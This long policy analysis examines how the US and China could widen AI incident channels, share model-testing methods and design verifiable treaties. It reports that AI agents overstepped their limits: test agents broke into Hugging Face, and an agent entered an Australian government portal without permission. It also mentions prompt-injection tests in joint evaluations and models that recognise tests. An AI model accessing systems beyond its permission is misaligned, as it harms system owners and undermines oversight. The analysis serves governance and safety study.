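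Reports of security holes need more care, because the owner of the affected computers needs the exact details to fix them, but anyone else could use those details to break in. A channel open to other countries would therefore have to send full details to the affected country and only a summary to other members.

### Two incidents in 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, an American platform where developers from many countries publish AI models. Nearly 700 agents took part, according to VOA. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI realised only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). A channel that relied only on developers' reports would have had no report of the attack for a week, so victims need a way to report too.

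Developers outside the United States, including in China, use models from Hugging Face and would want to know whether anyone had tampered with them during the attack. Washington could still have treated the attack as a domestic matter, since both companies are American. Researchers at Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, argue that the incident made sustained communication between the two governments more vital.

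The Australian case involved a third country directly. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent that was collecting Australian medical data entered a government health data portal without permission. CCTV News reports that OpenAI found this only in August, when it reviewed past activity, and told the Australian government by email on 10 September, nearly three months after the entry. OpenAI apologised publicly on 28 September, and the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called such incidents unacceptable.

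Suppose a US–China channel had been working in August, with a 48-hour limit for companies and another 48 hours for governments. OpenAI would have told Washington within two days. Triolo's trigger would not have required American officials to tell Beijing, because the agent had not entered a computer in China or the United States. Australia would have received no warning through the channel. If Washington had reported the case to Beijing anyway, as a useful example of loss of control, Chinese officials might have learned of a weakness in an Australian government portal before Australian officials did. The United States would probably have warned Australia privately, since the two are allies, but a country without close ties to Washington could not count on such a warning.

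If the channel had been open to all countries, Washington would have been obliged to warn Australia. Australian officials would have known within four days of OpenAI's discovery, six to thirty-six days earlier than they did. The channel would not have shortened the weeks-long delay before OpenAI noticed anything. Only better monitoring by OpenAI or the people who run the portal could have done that.

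Wide membership matters even more for models whose weights anyone can download, which many Chinese companies publish. As Lee and Hedlin note, developers can see much less of how people use such models after release. If a downloaded Chinese model caused an accident in Brazil, its developer might never know. Beijing would then have nothing to report, and the first warning would have to come from Brazil.

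### Two precedents for widening the channel

Two notification systems from the Cold War still exist. In September 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, a pair of offices that exchange routine notices around the clock. In 1986, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which any state can join.

| | Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers | Early notification convention |
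|---|---|---|
| Parties | The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia | More than 120 states |
| What triggers a notice | Events listed in other agreements, at first mainly missile launches | An accident that may send harmful radiation across a border |
| Who receives it | The other country's centre | Countries that may be affected, and the IAEA, which informs others |
| Time to negotiate | 22 months from the leaders' first agreement to explore the idea | Five months from the Chernobyl accident |
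| Where it has failed | Russia stopped its New START notices in 2023 | No government reported the source of a radioactive cloud over Europe in 2017 |

No third country joined the 1987 agreement that set up the centres, but the American centre now exchanges notices with more than fifty governments under other agreements, including some on military activities in Europe. In 2013, Washington and Moscow also agreed to use their link for cyber incidents. George Chen, a consultant whom Sedensky quotes, expects something similar for AI, with the US–China mechanism setting "a precedent that other countries may follow". But governments have to negotiate each extension, and small countries could wait a long time to be included.

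A channel between two rivals also depends on how well they get on. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend regular meetings with a narrow scope, partly based on the example of the two countries' military maritime talks. Those talks began in 1998, but China cancelled them in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. They did not resume until April 2024. If many countries belonged to the AI channel, a dispute like this would not have to stop warnings from reaching the others.

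The 1986 convention fits the Australian case better because a government must warn whichever countries a nuclear accident may affect. After the explosion at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing in public for two days, until Swedish monitoring stations had detected the radiation. Governments adopted the convention on 26 September, and it took effect a month later. They moved quickly because the accident had frightened them, the IAEA already existed, and the new duty was small. A government must report when and where an accident happened and help others estimate its effects, but it does not have to let anyone inspect the reactor.

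The convention also lets the country that had the accident decide whether the radiation could matter to anyone else, and nobody can punish it for keeping quiet. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large nuclear plant, but Russia denied responsibility. This weakness would be worse for AI, because radiation sets off detectors in other countries, but the owner of a damaged computer network may be unable to tell which model entered it, or whether any model did.

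The two approaches can be combined. Washington and Beijing could set up their own contact offices first, then write a short agreement that any government could join by naming an office. A member would have to warn another country's government within a fixed time of learning that an AI system had entered computers there without permission. The 1986 convention allows governments to warn each other directly, so an AI version could start without a new international agency.

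A member government would receive warnings about its own networks but have no right to full reports about anyone else's, so Washington could admit countries it distrusts at little risk. Military AI could be exempt from the duty to report, as nuclear weapons are under the convention, although the five main nuclear powers promised in 1986 to report accidents with their weapons voluntarily.

### The pledges on human control of weapons

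At their 2024 meeting in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and agreed to develop military AI in a prudent and responsible way. Both governments included the nuclear statement in their written accounts of the meeting, so a third government can read what it would be joining.

Bessent's account of the November 2026 understanding is broader and less clear. In his CNBC interview, reported by Reuters on AsiaOne, he once said humans would take part in "any military decisions", but elsewhere he mentioned only "major military actions" and the launch of a "major military operation". He also described human involvement, while the Lima statement calls for human control. Involvement is a weaker standard, which an officer could meet by approving whatever a computer recommends.

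CCTV News relays a CNN report from September that American forces prepared to board a merchant ship because an intelligence report said it was carrying nuclear material. An analyst's chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and officers discovered this only when they rechecked the report just before the operation. A pledge of human involvement would not have prevented the boarding, as the extra check did, because humans were already involved throughout.

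Beijing has confirmed only part of Bessent's account. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting, reports that Xi called on both countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". It presents this as Xi's own view, although it records some joint results, such as a plan to draw up an action plan for the wider relationship. It does not mention military decisions. Beijing may accept everything that Bessent described, but it has not published any such commitment.

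Neither government has explained what counts as a major military action or how anyone would monitor the pledge, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machines unless governments define which decisions humans must make. He also wants concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or escalate a war. Officials from several countries could work on such scenarios together without revealing their own systems.

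### Who could join the military pledge?

Britain and France could accept the Lima wording at once, because they have already made a broader commitment. In 2022 they joined the United States in promising human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. That covers the information leaders receive as well as the final order, which would matter in a case like the merchant ship's. China has not accepted this broader wording, so a text signed by all four governments would probably have to use the narrower Lima statement.

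Russia is the most obvious country to add, since it has made no comparably clear public commitment. It also has Perimeter, a partly automated system that Soviet engineers built to order a retaliatory strike if an attack killed the leadership. A Russian commander said in 2011 that it was still in service. Moscow might argue that humans retain enough control over Perimeter to satisfy the Lima statement, and other governments could not easily verify this. The nuclear dialogue that the American, Chinese and Russian leaders promised in Shenzhen would be a natural place to raise the issue. If Russia agreed, the five permanent members of the Security Council could add a sentence on AI to their 2022 statement on nuclear war. That statement would still not cover India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

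Most countries have no nuclear weapons, so they could support the Lima statement but would have no nuclear decisions of their own to keep under human control. A pledge about conventional forces would give them more to do. The main forum for it outside the UN is REAIM, a series of summits on responsible military AI that the Netherlands and South Korea began in 2023. The United States and China both endorsed the first summit's text. The United States endorsed the second in 2024, but China did not. Only 35 of the 85 countries at the third summit, held in Spain in February 2026, endorsed its text, and neither the United States nor China was among them. A written US–China pledge could bring both back to the series, though their support has so far declined with each summit.

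The American government has had trouble keeping nuclear and conventional promises in one document. In February 2023 it published a declaration on military AI that included human control of nuclear decisions, but it left this out of the final version that November. More than fifty countries have since endorsed the final version, though China and Russia have not. Washington and Beijing might do better to offer the nuclear sentence to nuclear-armed states and a separate statement on conventional operations to all countries.

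The UN talks on autonomous weapons deal with a different problem, weapons that choose and attack targets without further human intervention. An expert group in Geneva has discussed these weapons since 2017. It decides by consensus, so any participating government can block a result. By the end of 2025 it had a draft text but no agreement, and governments were due to take up its work at a review conference in November 2026. In December 2024, 166 countries voted in the General Assembly for further consultations, and only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against.

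Many of those governments want a treaty, and a promise about major operations would do little for them because a single drone that picks its own target is not a major operation in any ordinary sense. They could still support a written US–China text as a minimum, provided that neither power used it as a reason to end the talks in Geneva.

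## How could exchanges on model testing become international standards?

On 10 November, Bessent forecast that the United States and China would exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. Institutes from nine countries and the European Union already belong to a network that has run joint tests of AI models, but China is not a member. The US–China exchange could grow into an international standard in stages. The two governments would first agree on which dangers to test for, then run the same tests on the same models until they understood why their results differed. If they published their methods, institutes elsewhere could repeat the tests, and a standards body could adopt them. Eventually, a regulator in one country might accept a test carried out in another.

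There is no public record that the exchange has begun. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, which could include testing. The next day, however, Bessent said in the interview reported by The Straits Times that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

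### The institutes and their network

Britain founded the first AI safety institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025. The American institute (US AISI) became CAISI in June 2025. In November 2024 the two shared results from testing Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but they had run "separate but complementary tests" (MLex, *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results*, 2024). The following month, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published a joint evaluation of OpenAI's o1 that covered biology, cyberattack and software development, though even these close allies used their own methods side by side.

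CAISI also tests Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. In September 2025 it reported that agents built on a DeepSeek model were on average twelve times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents built on leading American models. Chinese officials have little reason to trust a comparison that a rival government designed and scored alone. If both sides accepted a method beforehand, such results would be harder to dismiss, whichever country's models did worse.

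The nearest Chinese counterpart to CAISI is the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a research academy under the industry ministry. The association mainly represents Chinese AI safety work internationally, while its members do the research and testing. A technical exchange would therefore probably need to include staff from the Shanghai laboratory or another member.

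The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began work in November 2024. A year later, at a meeting in San Diego, its members changed its name and mandate to concentrate on measurement, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation* reports that Britain coordinates the network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the members as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. The new focus could make it slightly easier for China to take part one day, because comparing measurements requires less political agreement than promoting a common safety policy.

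### Agreement on what to test for

Scientists from both countries have also contributed to the International AI Safety Report, which is broader than the "red lines" of 2024. Governments backed the review at Bletchley, and Yoshua Bengio chairs it. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026, and more than 30 countries and international organisations, including China, nominated members of its advisory panel. The United States backed the first edition but not the second, though American scientists still contributed to it.

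The 2026 report describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that a model's results in tests before release do not reliably predict how it will behave in use. Some models can also distinguish tests from real use, which makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of how they will behave after release.

The other document, the Singapore Consensus, is a list of research priorities. It came out of a conference in Singapore in April 2025 with more than 100 participants from 11 countries, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The document divides the research into building trustworthy systems, assessing risks, and controlling systems after release. It also argues that rival companies and countries share an interest in some safety research, much as competing aircraft makers benefit from fewer crashes. The participants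 could not commit their governments to share anything, but the list gives officials technical subjects that American and Chinese experts considered worth pursuing together.

Published frameworks for managing frontier risks overlap too. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, published one in July 2025. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI appeared the same month. Both cover many of the risks that OpenAI tracks in its own models.

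| Danger | Shanghai framework and tests, 2025 | EU code of practice, 2025 | OpenAI framework, April 2025 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Included | Included, with radiological and nuclear | Included |
| Cyberattack | Included | Included | Included |
| Loss of human control | Split into self-replication, deception, collusion and uncontrolled AI research | One category | Mainly as AI self-improvement |
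| Manipulation of people | Included | Included | No longer tracked |

The Chinese government's framework also covers the first three of these dangers. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University listed roughly the same three as risks that China and the US share, according to China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026).

*Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares more than 40 American and Chinese policy and company documents in their original languages and finds substantial overlap in concerns about transparency and reliability. These subjects are broader than weapons or loss of control and would be safer for a first exchange.

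The frameworks differ much more in where they set their risk thresholds. The Shanghai framework uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for risks that should stop development or release. OpenAI's 2025 version has "High" and "Critical" levels, and the EU code requires each developer to define its own risk tiers. In its first tests, the Shanghai laboratory found no model that had crossed a red line, but it could not rule out that most had crossed the yellow line for biology and chemistry. An American official could not translate that result into "High" or "Critical" without knowing which questions the laboratory had asked and how it had scored the answers. The common scale of risks that Chinese negotiators want to discuss would therefore need to be based on agreed tests.

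### One test, three scores

The network's pilot exercise in November 2024 showed how hard such tests are to standardise, even among friendly governments. American, British and Singaporean teams all tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on public *benchmarks*, fixed sets of questions with known answers. On a set of school maths problems, the Singaporean team first measured a score of 89.9%, while the British team measured 94.8% and the American team 96.4% (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024).

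The three teams exchanged code and transcripts to find out why. They had set different limits on how much the model could write while reasoning, and their software extracted its final answers differently. Correcting for these differences raised Singapore's score to 96.2%.

On a reading test, the teams deliberately varied the instructions. The British team gave basic instructions and no worked examples, and the model scored 73.3 out of 100. The Singaporean team gave four examples, and the model scored 77.5. The American team told the model to reason step by step and spent extra time refining detailed instructions, and the model scored 82.7. No team had made a mistake, but if a test of dangerous skills produced the same spread and a law applied to any model scoring 80 or more, the model would be covered under the American team's result but not the other two.

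Institutes in other countries joined two larger exercises in 2025:

| Exercise | Led by | Models | Subjects | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | US, UK, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | Maths, reading, general knowledge | 14, for general knowledge only |
| Second, February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, UK | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 (27B) | Safeguards, cyberattack | 10 |
| Third, July 2025 | Singapore, UK | Two unnamed models as agents, plus two open models for the cyber tests | Fraud, leaks of private information, cyberattack | 9, for fraud and leaks |

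In the second exercise, members translated 6,000 prompts to test whether safeguards worked as well in Farsi or Kiswahili as in English. A language model graded the answers. Its grades looked fairly consistent across languages until human speakers of each language checked them and found errors, particularly in languages with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) also reports that members saved time in the cyber tests by agreeing on prompts beforehand, a lesson from the pilot.

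The third exercise tested *agents*, models that can use tools such as email or a web browser to carry out tasks. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks in each language. In some, the user asked the agent to do harm. In others, the request was innocent, but a file contained a hidden malicious instruction or the task was easy to carry out unsafely. Averaged across languages, one of the two agents behaved safely in about 46% of tasks and the other in about 23%.

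Those figures depend heavily on who grades the tasks. Two other models also acted as judges. Depending on the language, one disagreed with the human graders on 15 to 36% of tasks and the other on 23 to 41%. Disagreement was highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The judges were usually too lenient, although both were stricter than the humans in Mandarin Chinese. In a US–China test, an automated judge's scores could therefore depend on the language each side used.

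The agents resisted hidden malicious instructions better in Farsi than in English, but the Canadian reviewers concluded that this was because the agents were worse at using the Farsi tools. The reviewers expect safety in Farsi to decline as the models become more capable. A regulator who saw only the pass rate might have concluded that the safeguards were working.

In the cyber tests, British, EU and Australian teams ran two benchmarks of hacking puzzles. Faulty test environments probably made the models look weaker than they were. In one puzzle, the agent was instructed to open encrypt.txt when the file was actually named encrypt.py, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of faults, such as missing files or unavailable services, in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. The agents could still have solved these puzzles by other means, so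 the faults do not explain every failure.

Seah and colleagues' report is also inconsistent in places. Its statistical analysis finds that Model E did worse as the testers made its output more random, but its summary of findings attributes the drop to Model F. The Canadian chapter gives one agent's safety rate in English as 57%, while the French chapter gives 60%. These errors are small, and outsiders can find them only because the network published the details.

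### Who runs the tests

Countries that join an exercise get unequal control over it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined each institute's role in the three exercises and found that the institutes leading an exercise also ran the models and built the analysis tools. Kenya, the only African member, progressed from grading Kiswahili answers to writing ten new fraud tasks, but there is no record that it ran a model in any exercise. Canada, a rich country, had a similar role, so money does not fully explain the division of work. The paper recommends giving participants direct access to the models and letting each lead part of the work. China would surely demand both, and smaller countries would have to negotiate for them.

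The United States helped lead the pilot but took no part in the third exercise, although that exercise used CAISI's version of one hacking benchmark. Adan and colleagues found no published joint exercise after July 2025. The network has since turned to guidance, and in 2026 it completed its first best-practice document, which complements an American government guide. The United States could offer this document to China as a starting point, though Chinese experts did not help write it.

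China would not need to join the network to compare results with it. Laboratories that measure chemicals or electrical current often test identical samples separately and then compare their results. Shanghai and CAISI could do the same with a downloadable model, starting with the pilot's maths and reading tests. These tests are too easy to measure the dangers of frontier models, so the two countries could use them to find faults in their methods without revealing anything sensitive.

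Other institutes could repeat the work if the two sides published their prompts, settings and scoring rules. The network has already done some of this. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), the full report on the second exercise's language tests, includes the instructions for translators and graders.

### Dangerous test results

Publishing tests of biological or cyberattack skills is harder to justify. A good question about making a pathogen more infectious, or a correct answer to it, may contain information useful to an attacker. A prompt that defeats a model's safeguards works for criminals as well as testers. Developers could also train a model on published questions, which would raise its score without showing what it can really do.

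Canada's AI safety institute has proposed "selective disclosure" as an answer, according to UK AISI. Testers would explain the purpose and method of a test but withhold hazardous datasets and the details of successful attacks on safeguards. In a US–China exchange, the division might look like this:

- **Published:** risk categories, scoring rules, model settings, harmless practice questions and known faults in the tests.
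- **Shared between governments:** the general result for a named model, and whether its developer has fixed a problem.
- **Kept at home:** hazardous questions and answers, working attacks on safeguards, and unpatched security holes.

Under this arrangement, two institutes could agree closely on harmless questions even if one used much easier questions in its secret biology test. An evaluator from a third country could compare the secret tests if both governments trusted it with them. Singapore is a plausible candidate, since it has led parts of all three joint exercises and hosted scientists from both countries. But neither government is likely to show a foreign institute its most sensitive tests soon.

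At a panel discussion in October, Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested a more modest start. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that he proposed "selective sharing" of limited information about worrying incidents, partly from public sources, before any negotiation over detailed disclosure rules. At the same event, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, recommended technical exchanges on loss of control and on models that behave differently when they recognise a test. He also asked how to build *sandboxes*, closed computer environments for testing, that could contain advanced models. Every country with a frontier developer has a reason to want an answer after the escape of OpenAI's agents in July.

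### Would an exchange help the rival?

The main objection to sharing test methods is that they can also help a rival's developers or army get more from their models. The pilot's reading scores support this objection. With the same model, the American team scored more than nine points higher than the British team, largely by giving it better instructions. Testers call this *elicitation*, and they need it to find out what a determined attacker could do. But an expert who explained to a rival how to draw out a model's hacking ability might be teaching the rival to hack.

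Much elicitation advice is already public, however, and the risk varies widely by subject. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, considered whether joint work could advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a rival opportunities to cause harm. They judged shared protocols and research on verification to be among the more suitable areas. An agreement on how to report a model's settings and score its answers would fit that description, unlike joint work to make a model better at finding security holes.

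Political distrust may be a bigger obstacle than technical leakage. According to Lianhe Zaobao, Trump said on 29 September, days after the Washington summit, that he did not want to work with Xi to govern AI because this would make it harder for American companies to build better products than their Chinese competitors. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials tend to see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). Chris McGuire, a former White House official, argued in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the September results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. A testing exchange would at least require less of both sides than a limit on models.

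### Technical standards and EU law

James Andrew Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, told the October panel that standards, principles and guidelines were a more realistic subject than arms control. The main international forum for AI standards is a joint committee of ISO and the IEC, in which the United States and China participate. Each national member has one vote, so even if the two countries brought a tested draft, they would still need support from others. The standards are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them.

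Developing an ISO standard often takes about three years, which is too slow for a list of hacking puzzles that next year's models will solve easily. It would make more sense to standardise how testers choose tasks, record settings, check for faults and report uncertainty. The institutes could then update the tasks more often.

To accept foreign test results, a regulator must also trust the laboratory that produced them. Chemical safety offers a precedent. Since 1981, OECD members have had to accept each other's safety data on chemicals if the laboratory followed agreed test methods and good laboratory practice. Each government inspects its own laboratories, and experts from other members check those inspections. India, Brazil and South Africa later joined the system without being OECD members. Companies avoid repeating the same tests for several governments, but each government still decides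 whether to allow the chemical. A similar system for AI could let Beijing and Washington accept the same test results and draw different conclusions from them.

EU law could give a shared test practical value before any such agreement exists. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them using standardised, state-of-the-art methods and to reduce serious risks. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The code of practice explains how developers can comply, and in many cases calls for independent evaluators. A developer whose model had already undergone a respected international test could use the results in its report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules.

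The legal benefit would be greater if European standards bodies adopted the method and the Commission formally recognised it. Developers that followed this *harmonised standard* would then be presumed to comply with the duties it covered, unless the AI Office had reason to think otherwise. The Office already knows the methods well. It was one of three network members that ran the cyber tests in the third exercise, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

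These rules apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, including American and Chinese ones, and publishing the weights does not exempt the most powerful models. DeepSeek or Alibaba could therefore have a commercial reason to use a shared test even if Beijing had promised Washington nothing. California's frontier AI law offers a smaller opportunity in the United States. It requires large developers to explain how they take account of international standards, so a shared test could influence American companies without a vote in Congress. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, has told Chinese state media that the state could try cooperation first if Washington moves slowly.

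None of this obliges the EU to accept a test by CAISI or the Shanghai laboratory. The AI Act allows agreements under which foreign bodies can certify some high-risk systems, such as certain medical or industrial products, but it has no equivalent procedure for general-purpose models. The AI Office can treat a foreign result as evidence and still run its own evaluation. It would probably run its own if it could not inspect the foreign test's questions, so the sensitive biology and cyber tests are the hardest for any regulator to accept from abroad.

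## What would binding rules for many countries require?

Binding rules would limit what governments can allow their companies to build, a decision that incident warnings and shared testing methods leave to each government. Such rules would need a limit that remains meaningful as the technology improves, a way for rivals to verify each other's compliance, terms that commit the United States and China at the same time, and a reason for other countries to join. Researchers have worked on all four problems, and one group has written a full draft treaty, but governments are not negotiating one.

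A binding text would have to use "shall" and specify exactly what the parties must do. The voluntary accord that American technology companies signed at the White House in September says only that the signatories "believe" each company "should" adopt certain controls, so nobody could prove a breach. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of CFIUS, the US committee that screens foreign investments, compares the accord with that committee's agreements with companies, which by law must be effective, verifiable and enforceable.

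### What the rules would cover

Many proposals base their rules on the amount of computing used to train a model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty of this kind, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that considers superintelligence a threat to human survival. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The upper limit is a tenth of the EU's threshold for the most powerful general-purpose models. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed the treaty's upper limit by mid-2025. People could keep using those models but could not train them much further.

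Officials can estimate how much compute a training run will use before it begins, and large runs need thousands of expensive chips. But compute is only a proxy for what governments want to limit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses compute because experts do not yet know enough to base a treaty on proof that a particular model is safe.

As training methods improve, the same compute threshold allows more capable models. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ calculations to train today would take less than 10²² in a little over four years, and developers could train it without asking permission. The largest group of chips that the draft leaves unmonitored, equal to sixteen Nvidia H100s, could then train it in about a week. A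 single invention can also speed up this decline. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary compute to about a seventh.

Governments could keep lowering the threshold, but they would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues would instead restrict research into better training methods, which they admit is controversial and normally a bad idea. Even with that restriction, a finished model could often do better if its owner used more compute on each answer.

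The treaty could limit other things instead:

- **Dangerous abilities.** A ban on models that can, say, design a biological weapon is closer to the real concern. But nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and test scores depend heavily on the testers. In September 2025 more than 200 public figures called for international "red lines" by the end of 2026, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI*. As of 25 November 2026, governments had not agreed on any binding ones.
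- **Release.** Outsiders can see when a company puts a model on sale or publishes its weights. But a rule about release would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face, because OpenAI was still testing them.
- **Security.** Developers could have a duty to protect model weights from theft. The required protection would have to improve along with the attackers, and foreign inspectors who checked it would learn where the weaknesses are. The duty would also mean little for companies that publish their weights, as many Chinese ones do, unless the treaty restricted publication too.

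### How could rivals check?

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) identifies two problems for any method of checking whether countries comply. Information that proves a country's compliance may also help its rivals, and a country cannot easily prove that it has no chips beyond those it shows inspectors.

| Method | What it can show | What it can miss | How mature it is |
|---|---|---|---|
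| Chip register | Who makes, buys and owns new chips | Smuggled chips and those sold earlier | Companies keep sales records; no international register exists |
| Location checks through chip software | Where a cooperative owner keeps a chip | Chips whose owners refuse the update | Weak against a determined government |
| Monitoring in data centres | Which declared chips are present and what they do | Undeclared data centres | Cameras are routine; checks on the computing itself are still in development |
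| Inspections | Whether a suspected building contains chips | Sites that nobody suspects | Long used for weapons, not for AI |
| Intelligence | Large sites, from their heat and power lines | Small sites, and often what the chips are doing | Major powers already have satellites |
| Whistleblowers | Secret projects and false declarations | Projects whose staff keep quiet | Some national protection, no international scheme |

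The stricter the limit on computation, the smaller the sites inspectors must be able to find. According to Scher and colleagues, intelligence services can probably locate data centres with 10,000 H100s, may or may not find those with 1,000, and would struggle to find those with fewer than 100. At the chip speed they assume, a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could exceed their limit of 10²⁴ calculations in about twelve days. A thousand chips is less than 1% of the lowest estimate of the number smuggled into China. With a limit of 10²⁶, a violator would need about 39,000 chips to exceed it within a month, and satellites would probably detect those. A looser limit is therefore much easier to enforce, but it allows more powerful models.

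Inspectors also need to know what the declared chips are doing. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes a way to check this without giving them the company's secrets:

1. A device on the data centre's network, called a tap, records the data that pass between machines.
2. The operator commits to the records with a *hash*, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered them.
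3. Inspectors select some records at random.
4. Computers with no outside connection check the sample, and the inspectors see only limited results.

Checking a random sample of records keeps the work manageable. If 1% of the records were false, checking 300 would find at least one false record about 95% of the time. But the method covers only machines that have taps, so it cannot detect an undeclared second data centre.

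Cryptography could eventually protect secrets better. Lawfare describes techniques that let one country run an agreed program on its private data and prove the result to another without revealing the data. *Verification for International AI Governance* proposes combining special hardware in ordinary data centres with a shared data centre that both sides have verified.

Much of the verification technology is unfinished. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, Amodo, which develops such tools, lists claims they might one day verify, such as that a company is using a model that passed certain tests, and asks governments and companies which claims matter most. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that secure monitoring features built into chips would take two to five years to develop, and expect adding them to existing chips to take another year or two.

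Until then, checks would depend more on people. A company's own reports are not enough, as the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out, so outsiders need access. The draft treaty would give inspectors access to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to twenty times a year in each country. But an executive council, initially only the United States and China, would have to approve each inspection unanimously, so either country could block inspections of its own sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a requested inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that convention's council votes against it. Even so, no member requested one in the convention's first 25 years, probably because a request amounts to a public accusation.

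Whistleblowers might reveal sites that inspectors have no reason to suspect. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, so a large secret project would probably have to recruit people known to others in the field. Their draft prohibits retaliation against whistleblowers and offers them and their families asylum. An engineer on a secret military project in either country would still risk prison, so a lack of reports would be poor evidence that no such project existed.

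### Terms that commit both powers at once

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint makes sense for each country only if it is confident that the other is under restraint too. A treaty's *entry-into-force* clause, which sets the conditions for it to become law, can prevent one country from being committed alone. Governments have designed such clauses in different ways:

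- The Montreal Protocol needed eleven ratifications, from parties with at least two-thirds of the world's consumption of the controlled chemicals.
- The NPT needed the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and forty other countries.
- The comprehensive nuclear test ban of 1996 needs all 44 countries on a list of those with nuclear reactors.

A condition based on market share would work badly for AI. Epoch AI estimates that the United States has 72% of the world's AI compute, so it could meet a two-thirds condition by itself. Only a threshold above 90% would guarantee that China had joined.

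A simpler condition would name the two countries. Suppose a limit on training took effect 90 days after the United States, China and twenty other states had ratified it. If the Senate approved the treaty first, American companies could carry on as before until China ratified too. In the earlier worked example, a large country lost 16 if it complied alone, but under this condition it would lose nothing by ratifying first. The parties would still need verification, because they would still be tempted to cheat once the treaty was in force.

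Naming the two countries also gives each a veto, which can keep a treaty from taking effect, as has happened with the comprehensive test ban. The United States and China are both on its list of countries that must ratify. Both signed it on the day it opened in September 1996, but neither has ratified it, and the US Senate rejected it in 1999. India, Pakistan and North Korea are also on the list and have not signed.

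Latin America's 1967 treaty against nuclear weapons let willing countries begin without waiting for reluctant rivals. By default, it took effect only after every country in the region had joined and outside powers had given certain guarantees, but any country could waive these conditions for itself. Most waived them, and the treaty applied among those countries from 1969. Brazil and Chile ratified but kept the conditions until 1994, the year Argentina ratified. An AI treaty could work similarly, with duties to test models and report incidents applying early among willing countries, and limits on training taking effect only once both the United States and China had joined.

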